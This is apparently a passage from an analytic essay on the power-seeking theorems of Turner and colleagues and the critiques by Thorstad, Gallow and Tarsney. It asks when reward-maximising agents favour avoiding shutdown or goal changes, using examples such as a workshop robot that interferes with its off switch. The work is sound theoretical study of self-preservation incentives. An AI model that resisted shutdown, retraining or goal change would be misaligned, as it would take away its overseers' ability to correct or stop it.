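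Regular shutdowns also affect the average. If the workshop robot loses 12 steps out of every 100, its average falls from 1 to 0.88, so under the average criterion it again has a reason to interfere with the switch.

### Uncertain restarts and altered agents

Even a small chance that nobody restarts the robot restores its original incentive to avoid shutdown. If that chance is 1%, a single shutdown lowers the workshop robot's expected average reward from 1 to 0.99. The expected discounted loss is about 22 units at γ = 0.999 and 112 at γ = 0.9999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1. Under the average criterion, the robot would do any finite amount of unrewarded work to remove the risk.

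The size of the risk does not change which reward functions favour prevention. Whenever the robot can do better by running than by staying off, any chance of permanent shutdown lowers its expected average reward. But if resistance carries a 2% chance of permanent shutdown, perhaps because humans retaliate as Zador suggested, the robot does better to accept the 1% risk.

Even if a restart is guaranteed, the robot may also come back changed. Suppose the operators remove a part during the shutdown, and the robot can no longer reach one of its ten 1-cycles. With continuous IID rewards, the lost cycle was the best one with probability 1/10, so the robot has a lasting reason to avoid the shutdown for only one reward function in ten. The same applies if an opportunity disappears while the robot is off.

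Changing the robot's goal can matter more. Suppose the operators give the robot a new reward function that always sends it to the garden. Accepting the change leaves only one possible future, much as permanent shutdown does. If the robot could otherwise choose between permanent shutdown, the workshop and the garden, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to those outcomes. Judged by the robot's old rewards, accepting the change is strictly worse in four of them. In the other two, the garden was the best destination anyway, so the change doesn't affect the average reward.

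This calculation assumes that the robot should judge its future by its present goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents tend to preserve their goals for instrumental reasons. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has. This problem does not arise within an MDP, because one reward function evaluates the entire future and a policy that accepts a harmful change scores lower by definition. The argument challenges using that definition to model rational agents in general.

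### How common irreversible choices are

Turner and colleagues say that forks seem "reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions", but they do not measure how common either is. Yu and Heidt consider irreversibility pervasive in real systems. A robot may go down a slope too steep to climb again, or damage its components by taking a risky route. These examples make irreversible choices plausible, but they do not do the same for forks with matching sets of cycles. Whether most reward functions favour going down the slope depends on what is at the bottom.

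Theoretical work often assumes that such choices do not exist. Dewanto and Gallagher, for example, assume that the MDP is unichain, meaning that each policy can settle in only one set of states. If such an environment contains a permanent shutdown state, every policy eventually ends there, so the agent can delay shutdown but not avoid it.

Knowing which states each action can lead to is enough to find the irreversible choices in a finite environment, even without knowing the rewards. Yu and Heidt's algorithm begins this way, using a method of Bather's to divide the states into groups within which the agent can move freely, plus states it only passes through. It then works out whether the agent should stay in each group or leave it.

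Whether a software shutdown can be undone depends heavily on what the operators do afterward. The shutdown is reversible if they restart an unchanged copy with the same task and opportunities, and permanent if they delete every copy. Retraining is an intermediate case, because the restarted system may no longer pursue the old goal.

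## How much depends on which reward functions are counted

Even when shutdown is permanent, the orbit theorem only counts reward functions. To make a forecast from that count, we also need to know how likely each reward function is, which the theorem doesn't specify.

The robot can shut down or go on to a workshop or a garden, and these three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible arrangements, and going on is best in the other four. But suppose an observer knows that the designers want the robot to shut down, and so gives each of the two arrangements that favour shutdown a probability of 45% and each of the other four 2.5%. For that observer, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 90%.

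This does not contradict the theorem, which also counts the two permuted versions of the observer's belief. Under each of those, shutdown is best with probability 5%.

In this example, each shutdown-favouring arrangement is 18 times as likely as each of the others. More generally, suppose the reward functions that favour going on outnumber those that favour shutdown by n to 1, and each of the shutdown-favouring ones is w times as likely as each of the rest. Ignoring ties, shutdown is then best with probability

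w / (w + n)

With w = 18, this is 90% for n = 2, 64% for n = 10 and about 0.002% for n = 1,000,000. So moderately uneven weights affect the forecast less when the majority is large. But designers who deliberately give shutdown the highest reward could make w larger than any n.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote to their definition of "most" and again in their discussion. Without prior information, they say, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the theorem's conditions hold, but the designers' aims are prior information.

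### Five ways to choose the rewards

The table applies five assumptions about rewards to one environment with 1,000 states. The robot can shut down or go to any of nine other states where it can stay, and it only passes through the remaining 990. The figures use the average criterion.

| How the rewards are chosen | Shutdown strictly best | Staying on strictly best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID from a continuous distribution | 10% | 90% | 0% |
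| 1 in one random state, 0 elsewhere | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| 0 or 1 in each state, by a fair coin flip | 0.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| One value for "on", another for "off", in random order | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 in one final state, with simpler choices more likely | 78% | 22% | 0% |

The first three assumptions treat all states alike, and for such beliefs the theorem's comparison is a statement about probability. The rewards do not have to be independent, since assigning a fixed list of rewards to states at random also treats all states alike. Such a belief suits an observer who knows nothing about the goal that distinguishes one state from another.

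### Simple reward functions

The last row uses a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions that a short computer program can produce. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight. In the table, specifying any of the nine other places takes five more bits than specifying shutdown, so each has 1/32 of shutdown's weight, and all nine together have 9/32 of it.

Turner tried to show that a simplicity prior could not make shutdown avoidance negligible. If a program produces a reward function that favours shutdown, adding an instruction that swaps the rewards of shutdown and the workshop makes it produce one that favours going on. If the instruction takes b bits, the reward functions that favour going on have at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of those that favour shutdown, or about one millionth for b = 20. Turner thought the true ratio was much higher, because many other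 permutations and programs also contribute, but the proof did not establish this.

The guarantee becomes weaker as environments become more complicated. A general program can search for a suitable permutation, but it needs a description of the environment, which adds to its length. Turner at first claimed that the same bound on b held for every environment, but later corrected this.

Rohin Shah ran into the same problem in an online discussion of Turner's later work. A reader asked whether the results would hold under a simplicity prior, and Shah replied that the conclusion would probably be similar, because every reward function that does not favour power-seeking has N counterparts that do, each at most slightly more complex. A critic objected that a program for one counterpart must also specify which of the N it is. This takes about log₂ N bits, so each counterpart has about 1/N of the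 original's weight, and all N together have no more weight than the original.

Shah accepted this but thought the argument still left power-seeking only a little less probable than the alternative. The critic pointed out that the program must also describe the environment, which could easily take more than 100 bits and so reduce the guarantee to less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Shah withdrew the argument and marked it as wrong, but still expected a similar, weaker effect in practice. The critic agreed that power-seeking might be more probable than the failed proof could show.

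A simplicity prior can cancel a very large majority. Suppose the robot has a million other places to stay, and specifying any one of them takes 20 more bits than specifying shutdown. Their combined weight is about equal to shutdown's, so a majority of a million to one becomes roughly even odds. If shutdown is as hard to specify as any other place, the majority is again a million to one. The result depends on which states are easy to describe, and this can vary with the programming language.

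### Rewards that depend on a few features

Designers rarely choose a separate reward for every state. They usually reward a few observable features, such as the number of dots Pac-Man has eaten. Most permutations of such a reward function across states would produce rewards that a designer couldn't express using those features. Turner therefore considered permuting the feature weights instead of the state rewards.

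This can remove the majority against shutdown. In the fourth row of the table, the reward depends only on whether the robot is on or off, so there are only two weights to permute, and shutdown is best in one of the two orders. This remains true even if the robot has a thousand other places to stay, although permuting the rewards of individual states would then give a majority of a thousand to one for staying on.

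The guaranteed majority can also be larger when reward depends only on features. In one of Turner's examples, going left leads to a triangle or a blank square, and going right leads to a circle, a star or a blank square. Permuting the rewards of individual squares guarantees only that going right is at least as good for half of each orbit. If the reward depends only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because the triangle can swap weights with either the circle or the star.

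Two options can look similar even though no permutation of the features maps one onto the other. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's x and y coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) or (1, 1). With weights of −1 and −2, the best reward on the left is 3 and the best on the right is −1. Left is still better when the weights are swapped, so going left is optimal for every reward function in this orbit. If the rewards of individual states were permuted instead, left and right would be optimal equally often across the orbit.

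According to Turner, the theorem carries over if swapping the states and then reading their features gives the same result as reading the features and then swapping their labels, and if the permuted weights are ones that designers might actually use. For example, a designer could reward an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II for the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights were negative, the agent might spend everything, although one reader suggested that with larger starting stocks it might first have to defeat an opponent who could interfere.

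Turner expected, but did not prove, that real methods of specifying objectives would be flexible enough to keep the necessary permutations available. The choice of permitted reward functions matters in other settings too. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* counts only goals consistent with the rewards used in training, and the count changes again when rewards depend on whole histories of actions.

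### Rewards that are mostly zero

In the second row of the table, a single state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. That state is shutdown in one member of the orbit and one of the nine other final states in nine members. In the remaining 990, it is a state that the robot only passes through, so all ten final states have an average reward of 0. The nine-to-one majority for going on therefore covers only 1% of the orbit. If the robot flips a coin whenever shutting down and going on are equally good, its probability of going on, averaged over the orbit, is 50.4%.

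Ties are even more common if one state has a penalty of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, as in the earlier corridor example. One member then favours staying on and 999 tie.

Using more rewards does not necessarily solve the problem. If a fair coin flip sets each state's reward to 0 or 1, staying on is strictly better 511 times as often as shutdown. But half of all reward functions still produce a tie, usually because shutdown and at least one of the other places both have a reward of 1.

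A critic of Turner and colleagues raised a related problem with their claim that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately. A reward function that ignores the vase gives the agent no reason to protect it. If most plausible reward functions ignore the vase, what most of the others favor is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

### Whether permuted values matter for a given agent

Thorstad argues that the count of permuted reward functions does not tell us much about how any particular agent will behave. In Thorstad's example, an agent in the eight-state environment has the values

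(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

for shutdown, start, the left entrance, the two inner states on the left, the right entrance and the two inner states on the right. This agent should shut down. If shutdown swaps its 3 with one of the 1s, the agent should go right, and if it swaps with one of the 2s, the agent should go left. But the agent maximises the values it has and not their permutations.

These values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. Under the average criterion, staying on is strictly better in 1,210 of them (72%), shutdown is strictly better in 321, and the two tie in the other 149. The 72% is a probability only if every arrangement is equally likely.

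Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to apply the count is to treat the shutdown-seeking agent as lucky, because slightly different training might have given it one of the other arrangements, most of which favour staying on. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent agent with some ability to learn values and reasonably good training, and points out that Turner and colleagues' model represents neither that ability nor the training.

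Thorstad supports the doubt with an analogy to human values. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery attractive, but it does not follow that he could easily have had those values. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and some crime is the best option in 18 of them. Adding more crimes increases this count without making a person much more likely to commit one.

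Turner and colleagues reply in advance that it may be hard to specify the members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem supports part of this reply, since choosing the right set of reward values is not enough to secure shutdown. The practical task is also harder than giving shutdown the highest reward, because an agent that shuts down immediately does no work.

How often designers would fail depends on the mistakes they make. Suppose they intend Thorstad's values but swap the rewards of two random states. Of the 28 possible swaps, the seven that involve shutdown (25%) make staying on optimal, while the other 21 leave shutdown best. In an environment with 1,000 states, where shutdown alone has the highest reward, a random swap would involve shutdown only 0.2% of the time. Reshuffling all the rewards would be far more likely to reverse the result if the agent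 had many other places to stay.

The orbit count is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of small, isolated errors. It is more relevant if training produces goals largely unrelated to the designers' intentions. Thorstad's analogy with human upbringing relies on this being unlikely, but upbringing is weak evidence about how machine training might fail.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Gallow calls the agent Sia and gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. These numbers are independent, have the same mean, and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

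In a single decision between two options with different expected consequences, each option is equally likely to be better for Sia. If the value she gives each world is reflected about the mean, a world 3 units above it becomes one 3 units below. These new desires reverse her preference, and the symmetry assumption makes them as likely as the old ones. The result needs that assumption, as the earlier choice between shutdown and a two-state loop shows.

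With more than two options, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two fair coin flips, each between two outcomes that no other option offers. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the certain outcome is best with probability 36.6% and each coin flip with probability 31.7%. Averaging the values of two outcomes makes extreme values less common, so a coin flip is less likely to be the best option. If the certain outcome were shutdown, this bias would favour it.

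Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. But Gallow distinguishes having more choices from surviving or having power in the ordinary sense, although they may coincide in particular decisions. Gallow concludes that we should not, in general, give better than even odds that an agent will choose actions that promote survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

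A critic of a draft of the paper objected that comparing two complete plans does not answer the question about instrumental convergence. For the robot with a workshop and a garden, shutdown is equally likely to be better or worse than the workshop, and the same is true of the garden. Yet avoiding shutdown at the first step is optimal with probability 2/3, because two of the three possible plans begin that way. Gallow's bias towards later choices captures this effect, but the even odds between complete plans do not.

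Gallow defended the assumptions about rational choice as standard expected utility theory. Gallow said critics should direct their objections at the distribution over desires and explain which distribution to use instead.

### Tarsney's random utilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what holds for all distributions that express ignorance about an agent's final goals, rather than choosing one. Tarsney is responding to Gallow and to the kind of criticism Thorstad (2024) made in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

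Tarsney uses finite decision trees with at least three possible final outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random when options tie. The distribution over utility functions has to meet three conditions:

- Permuting the utilities among the outcomes does not change their probability.
- Every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has some probability.
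- The probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

The utilities do not have to be independent, and their distribution does not have to be symmetric about the mean as in Gallow's model. Tarsney does not argue that real agents' goals are random or nearly random.

In this model, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney compares two options in four ways.

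| What the first option allows | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the second allows, and more | More likely than the second |
| Every lottery the second allows, with room to adjust it in every direction | Certain (probability 1) |
| A relabelled copy of the second's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as the second |
| A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | More likely than the second |

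The third comparison is closest to the orbit theorem, and extra lotteries alone do not make its result strict. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, the first with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and one extra option. But going up is better whenever A has a higher utility than B, and going down is better whenever B does, so the agent is equally likely to choose either.

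The conditions in the table are sufficient but not necessary for a strict result. For example, if shutdown, the workshop and the garden are the only outcomes, Tarsney's random agent avoids shutdown with probability exactly 2/3 under every permitted distribution. This holds even when ties are common, because the agent breaks them at random.

Tarsney's argument for survival uses the first comparison. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing as it would by being destroyed, survival would allow everything destruction does and usually more. This assumption is an idealisation, and it does not hold in the eight-state environment, where the shutdown state has its own reward that a running agent cannot obtain.

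Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and correctly predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent eliminate one outcome and gives the other nine equal probability. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

| Utilities | Best expected utility with the first option | Best expected utility with the second option |
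|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for nine | 1 | 11/12 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent satisfied with almost anything should choose the first option, while an agent that wants one particular outcome should choose the second. Distributions that satisfy all three conditions can come arbitrarily close to either case. So even when every outcome is treated alike, the prediction can depend on whether high or low utilities are common.

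The problem is smaller for an agent that could gain the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every utility function makes that much power attractive, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt would require giving up a lot. Tarsney expects the results to be much less informative about agents in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can get close to that much power and seeking power usually means giving something up.

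## Shutdown as one state or as many

To weigh reward functions against each other, we need a list of the states that can carry reward. Most examples so far represent shutdown as a single state. If a modeller splits it into several states, each with its own reward, the majority of reward functions against shutdown shrinks and can even become a majority in favour of it.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of m shutdown states or n living 1-cycles, meaning 1-cycles in which it is still running, and no other cycle is worth choosing. By the earlier lemma on 1-cycles, some form of shutdown is then best under continuous IID rewards with probability

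m / (m + n)

For n = 10, this gives the following.

| Shutdown states (m) | Some shutdown state is best | One given shutdown state is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.1% |

The corollary on 1-cycles still holds in the last row, since the agent usually avoids any given shutdown state, but it usually does so by choosing another one. The orbit results also reverse. The thousand shutdown states contain a hundred separate copies of the ten living cycles, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least a hundred times as many members of every orbit favour shutdown as favour staying on.

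The Pac-Man example depends on a choice of this kind, because Turner and colleagues give each final position its own "game over" screen. If the game instead showed the same black screen after every death, and the ghosts always caught the player eventually, every policy would end at that screen. Dying at once would then be as good as dying later under the average-reward criterion, for every reward function.

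### The Dreamland Problem

Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. His Dreamland Problem replaces the shutdown state of the eight-state environment with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any dream state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each dream state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. Three dream states are enough, one for a room's entrance and one for each inner state, provided that the agent can also stay in a dream state. If it had to keep moving, Dreamland would have no 1-cycles to match those in the rooms. Turner and colleagues' result for all discount factors then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering the left room. The same holds for the right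 room.

Comparing Dreamland with both rooms together using the theorem on cycles requires four dream states, to match the four inner states of the rooms. With uniform IID rewards, Dreamland is the best place to end up with probability 23.5% if it has one state, 56% if it has four and 97% if it has a hundred. By the reasoning that Turner and colleagues apply to shutdown, most agents should walk into a large Dreamland and stay there.

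Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues can either accept or reject this conclusion, and that both answers are costly.

- **If they accept it,** the danger has a simple remedy, which is to teach artificial agents about Dreamland. Thorstad holds that a threat must be durable, meaning hard to fix, before it can support a claim of existential risk, and this one would not be.
- **If they reject it,** the natural reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But the agent would then treat a large network much as it treats a single shutdown state, so we could not infer much about its behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

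In an earlier, 2024 version of the argument, Thorstad traced the count to two modelling choices by Turner and colleagues, who assign rewards directly to states and often represent shutdown as just one state. Thorstad doubted that the result would extend to an agent that thinks directly about the reasons for and against shutting down.

The conclusion is easier to accept than Thorstad suggests, because the remedy may not work. Most reward functions in the count favour Dreamland because they assign separate rewards to the dream states, as they do to the rooms. Telling an existing agent about Dreamland does not give it such a reward function. If the agent's reward comes only from delivering coffee, every dream state has a reward of 0, and Dreamland is no more attractive than an off switch. Designers who could reliably attach high rewards to dream states could just as well attach one to shutdown.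 An agent that did prefer Dreamland would also have no reason to do any work before going there.

To avoid this conclusion, Turner and colleagues could treat states as one whenever each of the agent's possible reward functions gives them the same reward. Dreamland would then count as a single state, and with ten living 1-cycles it would be best with probability 1/11, however large it was. But the same rule has to apply to the living states. If the ten places where the robot can stand have equal reward under each of its possible goals, they also count as one state, and the probability rises to 1/2. In general, with k distinguishable kinds of shutdown and j distinguishable kinds of running, the probability that shutdown is best is k/(k + j).

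The conclusion that most possible goals favor avoiding shutdown therefore holds only if those goals distinguish more ways of running than ways of being off. This is plausible for most goals that people would give a machine, since a running machine can do the job well, badly or not at all. But the theorem does not establish this claim about goals, and Thorstad is right to that extent.

This reply works even if the dream states are not exactly alike. Suppose they share a base reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each state's reward differs from the base by at most 0.05. The best dream state is then at most 0.05 above the base. Against ten living 1-cycles with uniform IID rewards, Dreamland is best with probability at most about 14%, no matter how many states it has. With a thousand fully independent dream states, the probability was 99%. Adding states has a large effect only if the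 goals in question assign them substantially different rewards.

### "5 googolplex" ways to lose a game

A similar dispute had arisen earlier in an online discussion of the theorems. A critic suggested that what the modeller draws as one state might really be a million states that look similar to us. Optimal policies would then tend to head for them, so the theorems would depend on subjective modelling choices. Turner had once accepted this objection but came to think it was wrong.

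Turner's example was again Pac-Man, and the question was whether the game-over state that follows capture by the red ghost could really be "5 googolplex" different terminal states. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner answered that the people who build the agent settle this when they decide what it receives as an observation, such as a game screen or a set of camera images, and what counts as an action, such as a number sent to a motor. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, these two encodings and the way the game works together determine the states and the transitions between them.

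On this view, proposing 5 googolplex game-over states makes a factual claim about the encoding, and implies that people could, in theory, write reward functions that distinguish all the variants. The claim is false for Pac-Man. For example, a screen of 224 by 288 pixels in 16 colours can show about 10^77,680 different images, far fewer than one googolplex. Turner added that if the claim were true, optimal policies really would tend to die immediately. Turner had thus accepted the Dreamland conclusion before Thorstad posed the problem.

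Another participant replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. A coarser version of Pac-Man could have three states, for the start, capture by the ghost, and survival, and survival would then have no numerical advantage over death. The participant thought that an agent using such a coarse encoding would play too badly to be useful, that the million-state alternative was needlessly complicated, and that reasonable encodings in between would mostly agree about power-seeking. Turner also found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it. The m/(m + n) table shows that the difference can be large.

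If we don't know which encoding a future agent will have, Turner treats this as ordinary uncertainty. We estimate how likely each design is and how likely shutdown is to be optimal under it. For example, suppose an agent has ten living 1-cycles. An observer gives an 80% chance to a design with one shutdown state and a 20% chance to a design with a thousand, and expects IID rewards in both. For this observer, shutdown is optimal with probability 0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 99.0%, or about 27%, most of which comes from the less likely design.

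Turner's reply rules out splitting states arbitrarily, because the particular machine fixes how many there are. The reply works best when the agent's observations contain everything its goal depends on, as a game screen may.

### When the world goes on after shutdown

A robot's cameras record nothing once it is off. If the state is whatever the robot observes, shutdown is a single blank state, which is enough for a goal that concerns only the robot's observations. But suppose the reward depends on the condition of a garden. The garden keeps growing after the robot shuts down, so the state has to include the garden's condition, and "off" then covers many states, one for each condition.

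These extra states do not by themselves make shutdown more attractive, because the theorem compares the RSDs available to the agent, not the number of states it passes through. Suppose the robot shuts down and the garden then alternates between winter and summer forever. This future has two states but only one RSD. A running robot could spend both seasons in the workshop, so we can match the two futures by swapping their two winter states and their two summer states. We can then apply the theorem on cycles to compare shutdown with the set of all other RSDs.

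If the running robot has two places to stay and can change places with the seasons, and every combination of place and season has a uniform IID reward, then shutdown is best with probability 4/15, or about 27%. Without seasons, the probability would be 1/3. Seasons lower it because a running robot can pick the better place for each one. After shutdown, the robot would have only one future in the garden, however many conditions the garden went through, because it could no longer influence which ones occurred. This differs from Dreamland, where the agent keeps making choices.

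The robot can also make choices before it shuts down. Suppose it can arrange the garden in any of w layouts, each of which stays as the robot leaves it. There are then w shutdown states. A running robot can keep any of the layouts and stand in any of p places, so there are pw living 1-cycles. With IID rewards, shutting down at some point is best with probability

w / (w + pw) = 1 / (1 + p)

The number of layouts cancels out, so with ten places the probability that shutting down is best is 1/11, the same as without a garden. But if the robot shuts down before arranging anything, it can only end up with the present layout. With a hundred layouts, that outcome is best with probability 1/1,100. Including the outside world therefore doesn't change the result about eventual shutdown here, but it strengthens the result about immediate shutdown.

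This calculation gives a separate reward to every combination of layout and robot position. If the robot's goal concerns only the garden, however, a finished layout is worth the same whether the robot is on or off. The robot then has no reason under the average criterion to prevent shutdown once the work is done, much as LeCun said of the coffee robot. It still has a reason to prevent shutdown before then, unless the layout is already the best one. If the garden needs upkeep, the robot always has a reason to prevent shutdown.

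The encodings do not determine how many of these states to include, because a robot that is off observes none of them. A critic asked Turner what the transition function looks like while the computer running the agent is down. Turner agreed that this complicates matters but expected the theory to give sensible answers once someone modelled the situation appropriately. For goals about the outside world, modelling it appropriately means deciding which later conditions of the world the goal distinguishes and which of them the agent can bring about before it is off. The choice of state can also remove the terminal state, for example if the state includes a log of the agent's actions that continues after its apparent death.

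### When termination means zero reward

Reinforcement learning software often instead treats shutdown as the end of the episode, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) gives the usual formal version, in which a terminal state has zero reward, although the step into it may have a nonzero reward. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown can have any reward.

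Under the zero-reward convention, splitting shutdown into many states has no effect, because all of them are worth 0. By the average criterion, shutdown is strictly best only if every living option has a negative average reward. Suppose there are n living 1-cycles, no other living cycle is worth choosing, and each reward is independently negative with probability q and otherwise positive. Shutdown is then best with probability qⁿ. The probabilities for n = 10 are as follows.

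| Chance that a living state's reward is negative | Shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 100% |

Adding living options still makes shutdown less likely to be best, unless their rewards are certain to be negative. The orbit theorem does not apply to this class of reward functions, because swapping the rewards of shutdown and a living state would usually give shutdown a reward other than 0.

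A one-time reward for entering shutdown has little effect on a patient agent. If shutting down gives a reward of 100 once and staying on gives a reward of 1 at every step, staying on is worth more at any discount factor above 0.99.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence on the sign of the rewards in a much more general setting. They studied AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI predicts by combining a huge class of possible environments, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, so if the probabilities add up to 0.98, the agent has a 2% chance of dying at that step.

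They prove that an agent of this kind has the same values, and so behaves the same way, as one that enters an inescapable death state with reward 0. The zero follows from leaving the missing outcomes out of the expected reward, so nobody has to write it into the agent. Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its environment and always has some action with a nonzero value. If all rewards are zero or more, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

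Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the value of death stays at 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. At each step, an agent can take a safe action with reward 1, or a risky action that kills it half the time and otherwise gives reward 2. The rewards at successive steps have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky action is worth 2/3.

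Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Playing safe is now worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent should take the action that may kill it. If we also lower the reward of being dead from 0 to −3 per step, the risky policy is worth −7/3, and playing safe is better again. Turner and colleagues' model allows this last adjustment because it gives shutdown its own reward.

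Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a serious design problem. The proposal also requires death to be worth zero to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. If we do interpret it as death, they point out, we have to assign a value to histories that end, and that value need not be zero.

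AIXI may also stop expecting to die. It can observe its own survival but never its own death, so each risk it survives makes a safe environment seem more likely. For example, suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a safe environment and to one that kills it with 10% probability at each step. If it survives twenty steps, it will consider the safe one about eight times as likely, even if it is in the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk eventually falls to zero along the path it takes. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

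Practical learning systems can have the same problem with the sign of the reward. In one common form of imitation learning, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the learner receives a reward that increases with D. A reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive (about 0.69 per step at D = ½), while a reward of log D is always negative (about −0.69 at the same D). With positive rewards the learner tends to prolong the episode, and with negative rewards it tends to end it as soon as possible, whatever the expert did. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

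*DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of small tests for these biases. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the second test and badly on the first, so a good score on only one may be due to the bias. A value of zero after termination is easy to mistake for a neutral default. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that when all rewards are negative, this value makes endings look too good and drives the agent back to them, even when they mean failure.

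*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the state after termination instead of fixing that reward at zero. The final step is then worth its own reward plus the discounted sum of the learned reward from then on, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains. With a learned reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that sum is 49.5. Ending the episode can therefore have a high or low value, depending on the learned reward.

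Using a single terminal state with one learned reward can also be misleading, because it merges endings that should be separate, such as completing the task and crashing. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, an agent that gets most of its expected reward from the terminal state may not learn to tell these endings apart.

Some training methods penalise shutdown directly. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops, with a reward of −1 for an action that triggers a stop and 0 otherwise. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The penalty causes this avoidance, however many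 states represent the stop. The lander avoids the actions that trigger stops and does not try to disable the switch.

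## Environments that never settle into a cycle

Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, so an agent with a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited. In a more detailed model of the world, however, shutdown may be inevitable, the state may include a record of everything that has happened, or there may be infinitely many states. The theorem on cycles is then of little use, but an agent can still have reasons to avoid shutdown.

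### A constant risk of shutdown

If the agent falls into permanent shutdown with probability ε at every step, whatever it does, then every policy eventually ends in shutdown and has the same RSD. Every policy is therefore average-optimal, and there are no differing RSDs for the theorem to compare.

Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for every γ close enough to 1, still separates the policies. Let r be the reward per step in some living state where the agent can stay, and s the reward of shutdown. An agent that stays on is still running after t steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, and it gains r − s over shutdown at each of those steps. Compared with shutting down now, staying on therefore gains

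(r − s) × [γ(1 − ε) + γ²(1 − ε)² + …]

As γ approaches 1, this total approaches (r − s)(1 − ε)/ε, which is about (r − s)/ε when the risk ε is small. The total is positive whenever r is greater than s. For r = 0.6, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the gains are as follows.

| γ | Gain from staying on, with the risk | Gain without the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 49.9 | 99.9 |
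| 0.9999 | 90.8 | 999.9 |
| limit | 99.9 | infinite |

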